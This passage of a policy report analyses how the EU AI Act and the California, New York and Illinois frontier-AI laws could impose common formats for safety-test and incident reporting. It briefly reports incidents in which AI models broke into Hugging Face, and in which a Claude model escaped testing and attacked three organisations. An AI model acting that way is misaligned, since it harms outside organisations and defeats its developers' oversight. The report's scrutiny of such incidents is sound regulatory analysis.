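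Economists call this unravelling. The review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats why it so often fails to happen as one of three main theoretical issues. The argument depends on several conditions, and AI developers' reports meet most of them poorly.

Readers have to be able to trust what a company publishes. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor looking at an audited financial statement, and its theory concerns sellers who provide information that buyers can verify. Outsiders can't verify a hacking score without the logs or access to the model. Testing also has to be cheap enough that its cost isn't a plausible reason for a company to publish nothing.

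Readers must also believe that the developer knows its own score. Suppose each of the five developers has a 50% chance of never having run the test, and readers can't tell which ones ran it. Some silent developers then have no score to disclose, and readers' best guess for a silent developer's score is about 41. Developers that know they scored 30 or 10 therefore gain by staying silent. They might gain even more by not testing at all, which is a good reason to require developers to run the test as well as disclose the result.

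Unravelling also requires readers to assume the worst when information is withheld, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants held private information and others had to guess it. Those with the information disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not suspicious enough of what they weren't told, at least without repeated feedback. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. A standard form helps with this by making omissions easy to see.

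A firm may choose not to disclose information about its product even when disclosure is honest and free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, showed that in some markets where products have many qualities and buyers care about different ones, a firm may prefer to reveal nothing, whether its product is good or bad. AI models differ in several kinds of risk, and a hospital and a bank won't rank those risks in the same order.

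The five scores in the example were all on the same scale. If each developer can choose its own scale, the developer with a score of 30 can publish a flattering number that nobody can compare with the others, and readers will learn very little from the disclosure.

### Six powers

A body needs six powers to impose a common format on developers who would rather not be compared. It must be able to exercise authority over them, demand the evidence, specify its format, verify it, punish noncompliance and revise the format. Plover's maker could exploit the lack of any one of these powers.

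The body may have no authority over Plover's maker, perhaps because the company is abroad and has no customers in the body's territory. In that case the format is also less valuable to everyone else. In the ten-developer example, if the three large developers are outside the body's authority, each of the others can gain at most $6 million from the format instead of $9 million.

A body that has jurisdiction over a developer but can't demand evidence has to rely on unravelling, where developers disclose voluntarily because others would take silence as a bad sign. A power to demand evidence must cover tests the developer hasn't run, or developers could avoid disclosure by not testing. If the body can demand evidence but not specify its form, it may have to compare two paragraphs from one developer with a sixty-page annex from another.

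Even with a common form, Plover's maker can write "ten attempts" after making only one, and someone has to read the logs or rerun the test to catch it. Honest developers need checking too, since the three institutes got different GSM8K scores without trying to mislead anyone.

Verification and punishment depend on each other. A developer responds to the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch one evader in four, a $3 million fine deters no more than a certain fine of $750,000, and no developer in the example would go first. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to start the chain. Without any penalty, the developers that gain from the format adopt it and those with something to hide stay out, so the records are missing where readers most need them. Buyers can also penalize a developer by cancelling an order, and regulators can do so by blocking a sale.

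The last power, revision, is the remedy for lock-in. A form designed for exam-style tests has no box for an agent's tools or token budget, but no developer will abandon the form alone, so somebody has to move everyone at once. But if the measurement changes every year, readers can't follow a trend.

One body doesn't need to hold all six powers. Standard-setting organisations, the committees in which firms negotiate technical standards, can specify and revise a form, but Farrell and Simcoe note that they typically can't enforce it. They rely on persuasion and on each firm's wish to match the others. Their endorsement still has some effect. Farrell and Simcoe describe a study in which other inventors cited patents more often after a committee had endorsed the technology. Governments can punish firms that don't comply, but they may lack technical expertise, fall under the industry's influence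 or lock everyone into the wrong standard.

A law or contract can combine powers that different bodies hold. A statute can require developers to use a committee's form, and a customer can write the form into a purchase agreement and send an outside evaluator to check the results. Wal-Mart, for example, helped settle a standard for radio-frequency identification tags by committing to one specification.

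If a law names one edition of a standard, the legal duty stays the same even after the standards committee publishes a better edition. If the law instead adopts each new edition automatically, the committee can change the law without a vote by elected officials.

### Who gets to write the form

Even developers who accept that there must be a common form have reason to fight over who specifies it. In the earlier example, Heron looks safer than Plover by a wider margin with one attempt per task than with ten. Heron's maker therefore has a commercial reason to argue for one attempt, and Plover's maker for ten, regardless of which better represents a real attacker.

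Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied such contests in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), a book about the private bodies that write international standards for products and financial reports. They argue that a firm needs technical expertise to have any influence, but that the winners also hear of a proposal early, while the draft is still easy to change, and arrive with an agreed position. Whether firms can do this depends largely on how their home country organises standard-setting. European firms do well in product standards because their national bodies present one position to the international committees, while American firms work through many competing organisations. In accounting, the Americans have the advantage because the United States has one central standard-setter.

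Firms that can't win a standards contest may still be able to delay the outcome. Farrell and Simcoe describe firms that try to block a standard when a rival is ahead in implementing it. They also cite Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several committees to keep new standards away from its core technology. When several committees compete, a firm can take its proposal to the friendliest one that users still find credible.

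By Büthe and Mattli's criteria, AI developers have an advantage, since they hear about new tests first and employ many of the people who know how the tests work. Hospitals, small evaluators and the public hear later, and they are scattered and short of technical staff. Setting standards early might reduce the developers' influence, because firms are less committed to their own designs at that stage. But Farrell and Simcoe point out that private firms also have little reason to contribute before they see a commercial opportunity, so early standards depend heavily on universities and government laboratories.

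A government doesn't have to know more than the firms to break a deadlock. In a model that Farrell and Simcoe describe, a neutral but poorly informed outsider can impose a standard when a committee gets stuck. This is often better than either letting the firms fight to the end or having the outsider choose at the start, because the committee's arguments give some evidence of the proposals' quality before anyone has to decide.

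## The case for regulators writing the form, as in the European Union

In the earlier example, Plover's maker earned more by keeping its own format than by sharing one, so it would refuse any voluntary agreement. People who want regulators to write the form have companies like this in mind, because a body without the power to punish them can only ask them to use a common format.

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a regulator that power. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. It adds duties for the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk. These rules took effect in August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, started enforcing the duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing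 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### What a fine changes

The largest fine for a model developer is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Plover's maker has sales of $10 billion a year, it could be fined up to $300 million. Adopting its rival's format would leave it $3 million a year worse off than keeping its own, so adoption would be cheaper if the chance of the maximum fine were above 1%. In the ten-developer example, a chance of just over 2.5% would persuade even a large developer with the same sales to go first. On these numbers, a regulator could get the whole industry to adopt a common format even if it rarely caught anyone.

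Foreign developers that sell in Europe must still follow EU rules, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web. She added that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation is punishable in itself. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirms that only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so developers can't look for a lenient regulator among the 27 member states. The Next Web also reports that the EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. Since August, the Commission has had the power to demand such access.

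The calculation holds only if the regulator can fine a developer for using the wrong form, which the AI Act mostly doesn't allow. The regulator can fine a developer for failing to test, document or report, but the forms that cover models are largely voluntary.

### Binding duties and voluntary forms

| Part of the Act | What it provides | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Developers keep technical documentation with a minimum list of contents and give it to the AI Office on request | Yes, but the layout is free |
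| Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | Yes, but the Act names no test or report form |
| Article 56 | Codes of practice describe ways to meet these duties | No |
| Article 41 | The Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver | Partly: a developer can depart from them if it justifies an equivalent solution |
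| Article 91 | The Commission can demand documents and other information | Yes |
| Article 92 | The AI Office can evaluate a model itself | Yes |
| Article 101 | The Commission can fine developers | Yes |

Under Annex XI, the documentation for every general-purpose model must include its intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, licence, training process, data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must also include the evaluation strategy, criteria, metrics and results, and describe any red-team testing.

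Article 55 comes closer to requiring a common method. It obliges developers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Springlex's online copy of the law, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). But the Act doesn't specify the protocols, and the government institutes that specialise in testing are still developing their own for AI agents. Until someone settles which protocols to use, two developers can use different published ones and both argue that they comply.

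A developer can show that it complies in three ways. It can rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. It can follow a harmonised standard, which creates a legal presumption that it complies. Or it can do neither and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Article 53 gives the Commission its clearest power over measurement. The Commission can issue rules on how developers measure and calculate what they put in the documentation, expressly to make the results comparable and verifiable. The rules could arguably extend to the number of attempts at a hacking test, because the article mentions computing power and energy use only "in particular" and Annex XI also covers evaluation results. A developer would probably challenge that in court.

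### The forms in the Code of Practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process that the AI Office ran, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Model Documentation Form is a form in the ordinary sense, with an entry for each item and marks to show whether the item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) groups the entries under eight headings:

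- licensing and distribution
- the model's name, version, release date and maker
- technical specifications
- intended and approved uses
- what the model needs in order to work with other software
- training methods
- training data
- energy and computing power

Developers keep the form for at least ten years and have 14 days to give companies that build on the model the information they need. None of the form's eight headings covers tests for dangerous capabilities.

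Those go in the Safety and Security Model Report, which only developers of systemic-risk models have to write. The report is closer to an essay with compulsory headings. The developer describes the model and its behaviour, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and says what would make that judgement invalid. It also documents how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, attaches reports from outside evaluators, and notes anything that has changed the overall level of risk. Under the Code, the developer must report how it ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the results compare with human scores and earlier versions. It must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and more if the AI Office asks.

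This is much better than what readers of public reports get. Heron's ten attempts and Plover's one would belong in the account of elicitation, so an official with both reports could see why the scores of 61 and 46 aren't comparable. Five samples wouldn't be enough to convert one score into the other, but the AI Office could ask for the rest. A hospital couldn't do the same, because the full report goes only to the AI Office. Developers publish just a summary, and only when needed to reduce risks.

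When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, it included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the list. (The Commission's announcement of August 2026 mentions more than 180 signatories, but they signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.)

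Meta has the same legal duties as the companies that signed the Code. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it has to explain how it meets those duties, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information. The Code is therefore something of a reference point even for a company that rejects it. But such a company can still choose its own format, and it faces no fine for doing so if the Commission finds its measures adequate.

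### Two incident templates

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve models with systemic risk. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025) describes it as a means of demonstrating compliance with Article 55, with fields that match the information required under the Code. The Code's list covers:

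- when the incident began and ended
- the harm, and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved, and the evidence of its role
- what the developer has done or plans to do
- what it recommends that the authorities do
- the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed
- related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near-misses

The developer has two days to send a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It then updates the report until the matter is closed. The Code sets these deadlines, whereas the Act requires only that the developer report "without undue delay".

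The other template is for high-risk AI systems, such as AI safety components in medical devices and products that screen job applicants. Their makers will report under Article 73, usually to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented the draft in September, with guidance on definitions and on how the duty fits with other reporting laws. The Commission wanted the template to align with the OECD's common reporting framework, which would give European reports some of the same fields as reports from elsewhere. Article 73 also requires the company to investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, and allows it to send an incomplete report first.

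A single failure could involve both templates. If a firm builds a hiring tool on the model Heron and the tool goes badly wrong, the firm may have to file a report on the tool, and Heron's maker may have to file one on the model.

### Cyber incidents have a separate form

If Heron broke into a hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the attack under a different law. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, covers organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. Until recently, each country could design its own form.

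In May 2026 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which the member states work with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, adopted common templates for reporting cyber incidents. Digital Watch's *EU adopts unified cyber incident reporting templates under NIS2* reports that the Commission plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under powers in an existing law. NIS2 expressly allows the Commission to set the format of notifications this way. The AI Act has no matching clause for incidents involving general-purpose models.

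This is good evidence that a regulator can replace many formats with one, but not that it can do so quickly. The EU adopted NIS2 in December 2022, and the common templates came more than three years later.

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single entry point, where a company could file one report that would reach every authority entitled to it. It would handle reports under NIS2 and the EU's laws on personal data, financial firms' digital resilience, electronic identification and the resilience of critical organisations, but not reports of AI Act incidents. The hospital would therefore report through the entry point and Heron's maker would write to the AI Office, and officials would have to work out that both were describing the same break-in.

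### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The entry point is part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus. A separate law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026. It kept the duties on general-purpose models in place but postponed those on high-risk systems. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so the draft template for high-risk incidents has no practical use until they apply.

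The amendments also weakened the Commission's power over formats in two places. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plans that makers of high-risk systems must write for monitoring their products after sale. The new text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, calls for "guidance, including a template" by September 2027. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code of practice and give it general validity throughout the Union. In the new version, the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes its opinion.

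The Commission has kept one stronger power, which lets it issue common rules for meeting the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it finds the code for general-purpose models inadequate. This is an awkward way to make a good form compulsory, because the Commission would first have to declare the existing code inadequate.

The Act does make one form compulsory. Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they will have to use the AI Office's template once it is final and send the results to a national authority. The duty starts in December 2027. A town council that buys an AI system to assess benefit claims will therefore have less choice over the format of its reporting than a frontier model developer.

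### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before it could compel either to answer. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. According to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, the talks had begun by 31 July, two days before the AI Office's powers took effect.

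By early September, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, to some of the most advanced developers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says the Commission left out some companies because it had recently been in close dialogue with them. This is a poor way to get comparable records, since some developers answer written questions and others explain themselves in meetings, though the approach may be sensible supervision.

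OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. This supports the case for regulators, because two companies that had signed the Code and were under intense public scrutiny still didn't volunteer enough to satisfy the AI Office.

According to Uuk's summary, the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. Complete reports on the November 2025 template would have answered most of that. Either the companies hadn't filed such reports for every event, perhaps because they didn't think the law required it, or the reports weren't good enough.

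The Commission had not formally begun investigating the two companies in October, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described it as already doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

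### Whether the research exemption covers internal testing

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies have an obvious defence, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, and both incidents happened during tests. OpenAI can also argue that the exclusion never ends for a model that never goes on sale. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report as finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

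Andrš nevertheless argues that the Act may cover unreleased models, and Article 55 offers some support. It requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if the Act applied only after release, although a company could reply that it refers to the further development of models already on sale.

The exclusion also doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Although the models attacked real organisations, a model that escapes from a simulation by accident doesn't fit that definition well.

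The Act's preamble may help the Commission more. It suggests that a model used purely for internal processes can stay outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. An internal model that breaks into other organisations' systems may not meet the last condition. But a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and can't override its articles.

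Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion looks strongest for a model that OpenAI never meant to release and much weaker for any model involved that was already on the market, but a court may have to decide.

The answer matters for formats because a developer has to file an incident report only if the law covers the incident. Developers run their most capable models internally for months before anyone else can use them. If the exclusion covers everything that happens in those months, the AI Office will have a good form for incidents involving released models, but it will have no right to a report when an unreleased model escapes the developer's control.

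### The Act measured against the six powers

The Commission has authority over any developer that sells in Europe, subject to the dispute over internal testing. A developer could avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but the paperwork is a small burden compared with losing a large market. The Commission's power to demand evidence is even stronger, because Article 91 covers additional information as well as the documents that the Act requires, and Article 55 obliges developers to run tests as well as report on them.

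The Commission's power to specify the form is weaker than the Act's reputation suggests. For models, it has a voluntary code, a voluntary incident template and some backup powers that are slow or awkward to use. It can still influence the form a good deal, because a developer that uses the Code knows what the AI Office expects and doesn't have to argue for a different approach. That is probably enough to persuade a company with no strong reason to differ.

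Verification depends on staff. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model through an interface, ask for its source code and appoint outside experts to help. Its scientific panel of 60 independent experts first met only in the summer of 2026. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, the AI Office is to receive "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget process. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask for the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results.

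The same amendments gave the AI Office stronger inspection powers over AI systems, but not over the models themselves. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, officials investigating the chatbot can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. If the company obstructs them, it can face penalties for each day of delay.

The Commission has the power to impose large fines on model developers but hasn't yet used it. Politics may limit that power as much as law does. After the EU fined Google $1 billion under a different statute in July 2026, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web. If developers expect the Commission to hold back for fear of tariffs, they could put the chance of a maximum fine below the 1% that would have swayed Plover's maker.

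Revising the form is easier, partly because so little of it is binding. The Commission can replace a voluntary template without new legislation, and it can amend Annex XI through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Making the forms compulsory would strengthen the Commission's power to specify them but make them somewhat harder to revise.

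### The objections on burden and method

Companies complain that the Act is a burden, and the EU's own lawmakers partly agree. The preamble to the July 2026 amendments says that complying has been harder than expected because the standards for high-risk systems were late, as were the national bodies meant to check compliance. Companies had duties without enough guidance on how to meet them, which is a reason to write the forms sooner. The Commission also defends the NIS2 templates as a way to reduce paperwork.

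The burden is heavier for a small company, which has to spread the cost over fewer sales. To ease this, the amendments provide a simplified documentation form for smaller makers of high-risk systems. A company can choose whether to use it, but the bodies that assess its product have to accept it. The Safety and Security Model Report applies only to the most capable models, and most of their developers can afford to write one.

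The objection that a common form doesn't produce a common measurement is harder to answer. Under the Code, each developer defines its own risk tiers and criteria for an acceptable risk, and can express its estimates in numbers, in words or as something in between. Heron's maker could report a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe and Plover's maker a "moderate" risk, both under the right heading, and nobody could tell which risk was larger.

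Defenders of the Act can reply that the forms at least show where the methods differ, which most public reports don't. They can also point to Article 92, under which the AI Office could run the same tests on every major model sold in Europe, with the same tools, budget and number of attempts, and compare the results directly. The Office can do so only when a developer's information is insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks, but a regulator with enough staff could still make considerable use of this power. Its most comparable evidence would then come from its own tests, whatever form the developers used for theirs.

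## The case for compelling disclosure and leaving the form open, as in the United States

The European Union gave a regulator strong powers but left most of its forms for AI models voluntary. Supporters of the main US AI safety laws also want to leave the form open, and argue that this is the right way to begin. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that compel the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The laws list the subjects a developer must cover and leave most of the rest to the developer.

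### Why let the companies write first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state's governor, based its principles on an ethos of "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for the idea in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They propose trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would then check what the companies say.

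Supporters expect the disclosures to produce better rules later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes a similar plan, in which the state starts with structured transparency and builds the evidence for future regulation without freezing the technology.

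If developers describe their tests in their own ways for a few years, regulators can see which details experts keep asking for and write those into a form. A legislature writing a form for hacking tests in 2023 would probably have asked for a score on a set of questions. It would have had little reason to ask how many tokens an agent could use, although UK AISI's tests later showed how much that matters. Once ten developers had built their systems around that form, none would have wanted to abandon it alone.

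Singer and colleagues don't think the present laws are the end of the matter. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also expect early decisions, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, to shape the state's approach for years. That is awkward for anyone who hopes for a better form later, since companies can get as used to a loose arrangement as to a bad form. (Some contributors to the report have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the outcome. One is now at the California office that receives incident reports, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser is at OpenAI.)

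### What California specifies

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

| Document | Who writes it | What the law specifies | Who receives it |
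|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Ten topics | The public |
| Transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | Seven basic facts, and four summaries from large developers | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | A report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Four items | Office of Emergency Services |

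In the framework, the developer describes how it "approaches" each topic, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and protecting unreleased models from theft. An earlier version of the bill would have required testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, independent audits, but legislators dropped both requirements, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025).

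The seven basic facts in a transparency report include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but none concerns safety tests. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took to follow their frameworks.

SB 53 standardises only the list of topics developers must cover, although its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and Brookings describes the frameworks as standardised. Developers can put the required information anywhere in a system card, and the law encourages them to match industry best practice but doesn't require it. If the makers of Heron and Plover ran their hacking tests as part of their risk assessments, they could publish scores of 61 and 46 without saying that Heron had ten attempts and Plover one. The EU's Code would at least have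 them explain their elicitation to the AI Office.

A developer can, however, make a form binding on itself, because SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. If Plover's maker promises to state the number of attempts in every report, it must do so. But a company that promises less gives the state less to enforce, so developers also have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The first of the ten topics a framework must address is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body published a reporting format, every large developer would have to address such standards in its framework, though it could still explain why it preferred its own format.

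The incident report comes closest to a standard form. It covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Office of Emergency Services sets up the reporting channel and could arguably add questions, since the law requires only that the channel include these four items. But the only regulations SB 53 expressly lets the office adopt concern federal equivalents.

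Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code also requires the office to send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. This summary is one of the main ways lawmakers could learn what a better incident form should contain. Staff can count the dates and the yes-or-no answers about internal use, but will have to read and classify everything else by hand.

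California's law is clearer than the EU's about internal use. OpenAI may be able to argue in Europe that a model it never sells falls outside the AI Act. California requires large developers to cover risks from internal use in their frameworks and to send the state regular summaries of those risks. The law specifies no fields for the summaries, so they may range from a paragraph to fifty pages.

### When a federal document can replace the state's

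SB 53 lets developers follow federal standards for incident reporting instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it addresses catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated document complies with California's incident rules if it meets the federal standards, and violates California law if it doesn't.

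Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on any developer that chose this route. The *Key Practices* from NIST, NSA and CISA might qualify, if the office judged them strict enough. But the provision covers only incident reports, so no federal document can replace the framework or the transparency report. The federal document also doesn't have to require reporting to California, so the state might not learn of the incidents. New York has the same arrangement but makes developers send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time.

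### New York's power to write a form

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, a week after President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. On 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended version, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's ten topics, the contents of its transparency report and its four incident items almost word for word.

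*New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York as identical. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluator METR for laboratory staff, says that New York requires more detailed frameworks. The disagreement stems from a small difference in wording. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" a topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. Until a regulator or court says how much detail is enough, a developer can reasonably publish one framework for both states.

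New York has gone further than California in giving an office control over the form. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement "in the form and the manner prescribed by the office", a new body within the Department of Financial Services. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The act lists information about the company, such as its names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and lets the office require other information. The office could try to require test results under that clause, but a developer would object that the section is about registration.

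The office's general power to make rules is more promising. It can adopt regulations to implement the act, and it "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A standard annex on evaluations, with fields for attempts, tools and token budget, would fit that description. Developers could argue that a power to consider requirements is not a power to impose them, and that the act already accepts a system card as a valid transparency report. The second argument would be stronger against a rule about layout than against a rule requiring additional facts.

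The department has been at the forefront of cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its AI office is small and made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

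Some in New York already propose a stronger law that would require independent, state-licensed audits and give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), its act is very similar in scope and substance to the other two, with the prominent exception that it requires an annual audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties on frameworks and audits begin on 1 January 2028.

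The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the audit report must assess the company's internal controls and whether the company substantially complies with the act. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

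Auditors may do more than the statute to promote common formats, since they tend to develop standard checklists for work they repeat at several companies. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Suppose Heron's maker promises ten attempts per task, Plover's maker promises one, and both keep their promises. An honest auditor would pass both companies, even though their scores would not be comparable.

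### Small fines and little checking

Of the six powers a body needs to impose a format, reach is the one the state laws best provide. Several of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and few companies would give up customers in New York to avoid modest disclosure requirements.

The states' power to demand evidence is narrower than the European Commission's. They can insist on the documents their laws list. SB 53 doesn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to request the logs behind a score or to test a model itself, and it doesn't require a developer to run any particular test unless the developer has committed to it in its framework.

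This is a serious gap in a policy called "trust but verify". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may be more effective than that suggests, because SB 53 protects safety staff, who are the people most likely to know that a report is false. They are less likely to come forward because a report leaves out a test setting that the company didn't have to include.

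The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer that fails to file its disclosure statement in New York faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. In both states the larger penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones have duties that carry no corresponding fine.

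Plover's maker would lose $3 million a year by switching to its rival's format. Even if California fined it the maximum every year, it would lose less by paying than by switching. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would equal the loss from switching. In Europe, the company could be fined $300 million. A state could raise the total by treating each deficient report as a separate violation, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity. But neither state can punish a company for using an unusual format until it requires a different one.

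New York can revise its requirements by regulation, which is quicker than passing a law. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the act every year, but only to its definitions of the models and developers covered. Changing what a framework or transparency report must contain would take a new statute.

### Federal power without a public form

The federal government can do much more than a state to a developer that won't cooperate. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the episode and adds that OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that could lose weeks of sales has a far stronger reason to comply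 than one facing a $1 million fine. If the Commerce Department had published a reporting format and made release depend on it, developers would probably have adopted it within weeks.

It published no such format. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which evidence to record, and other readers can't learn from what the government received.

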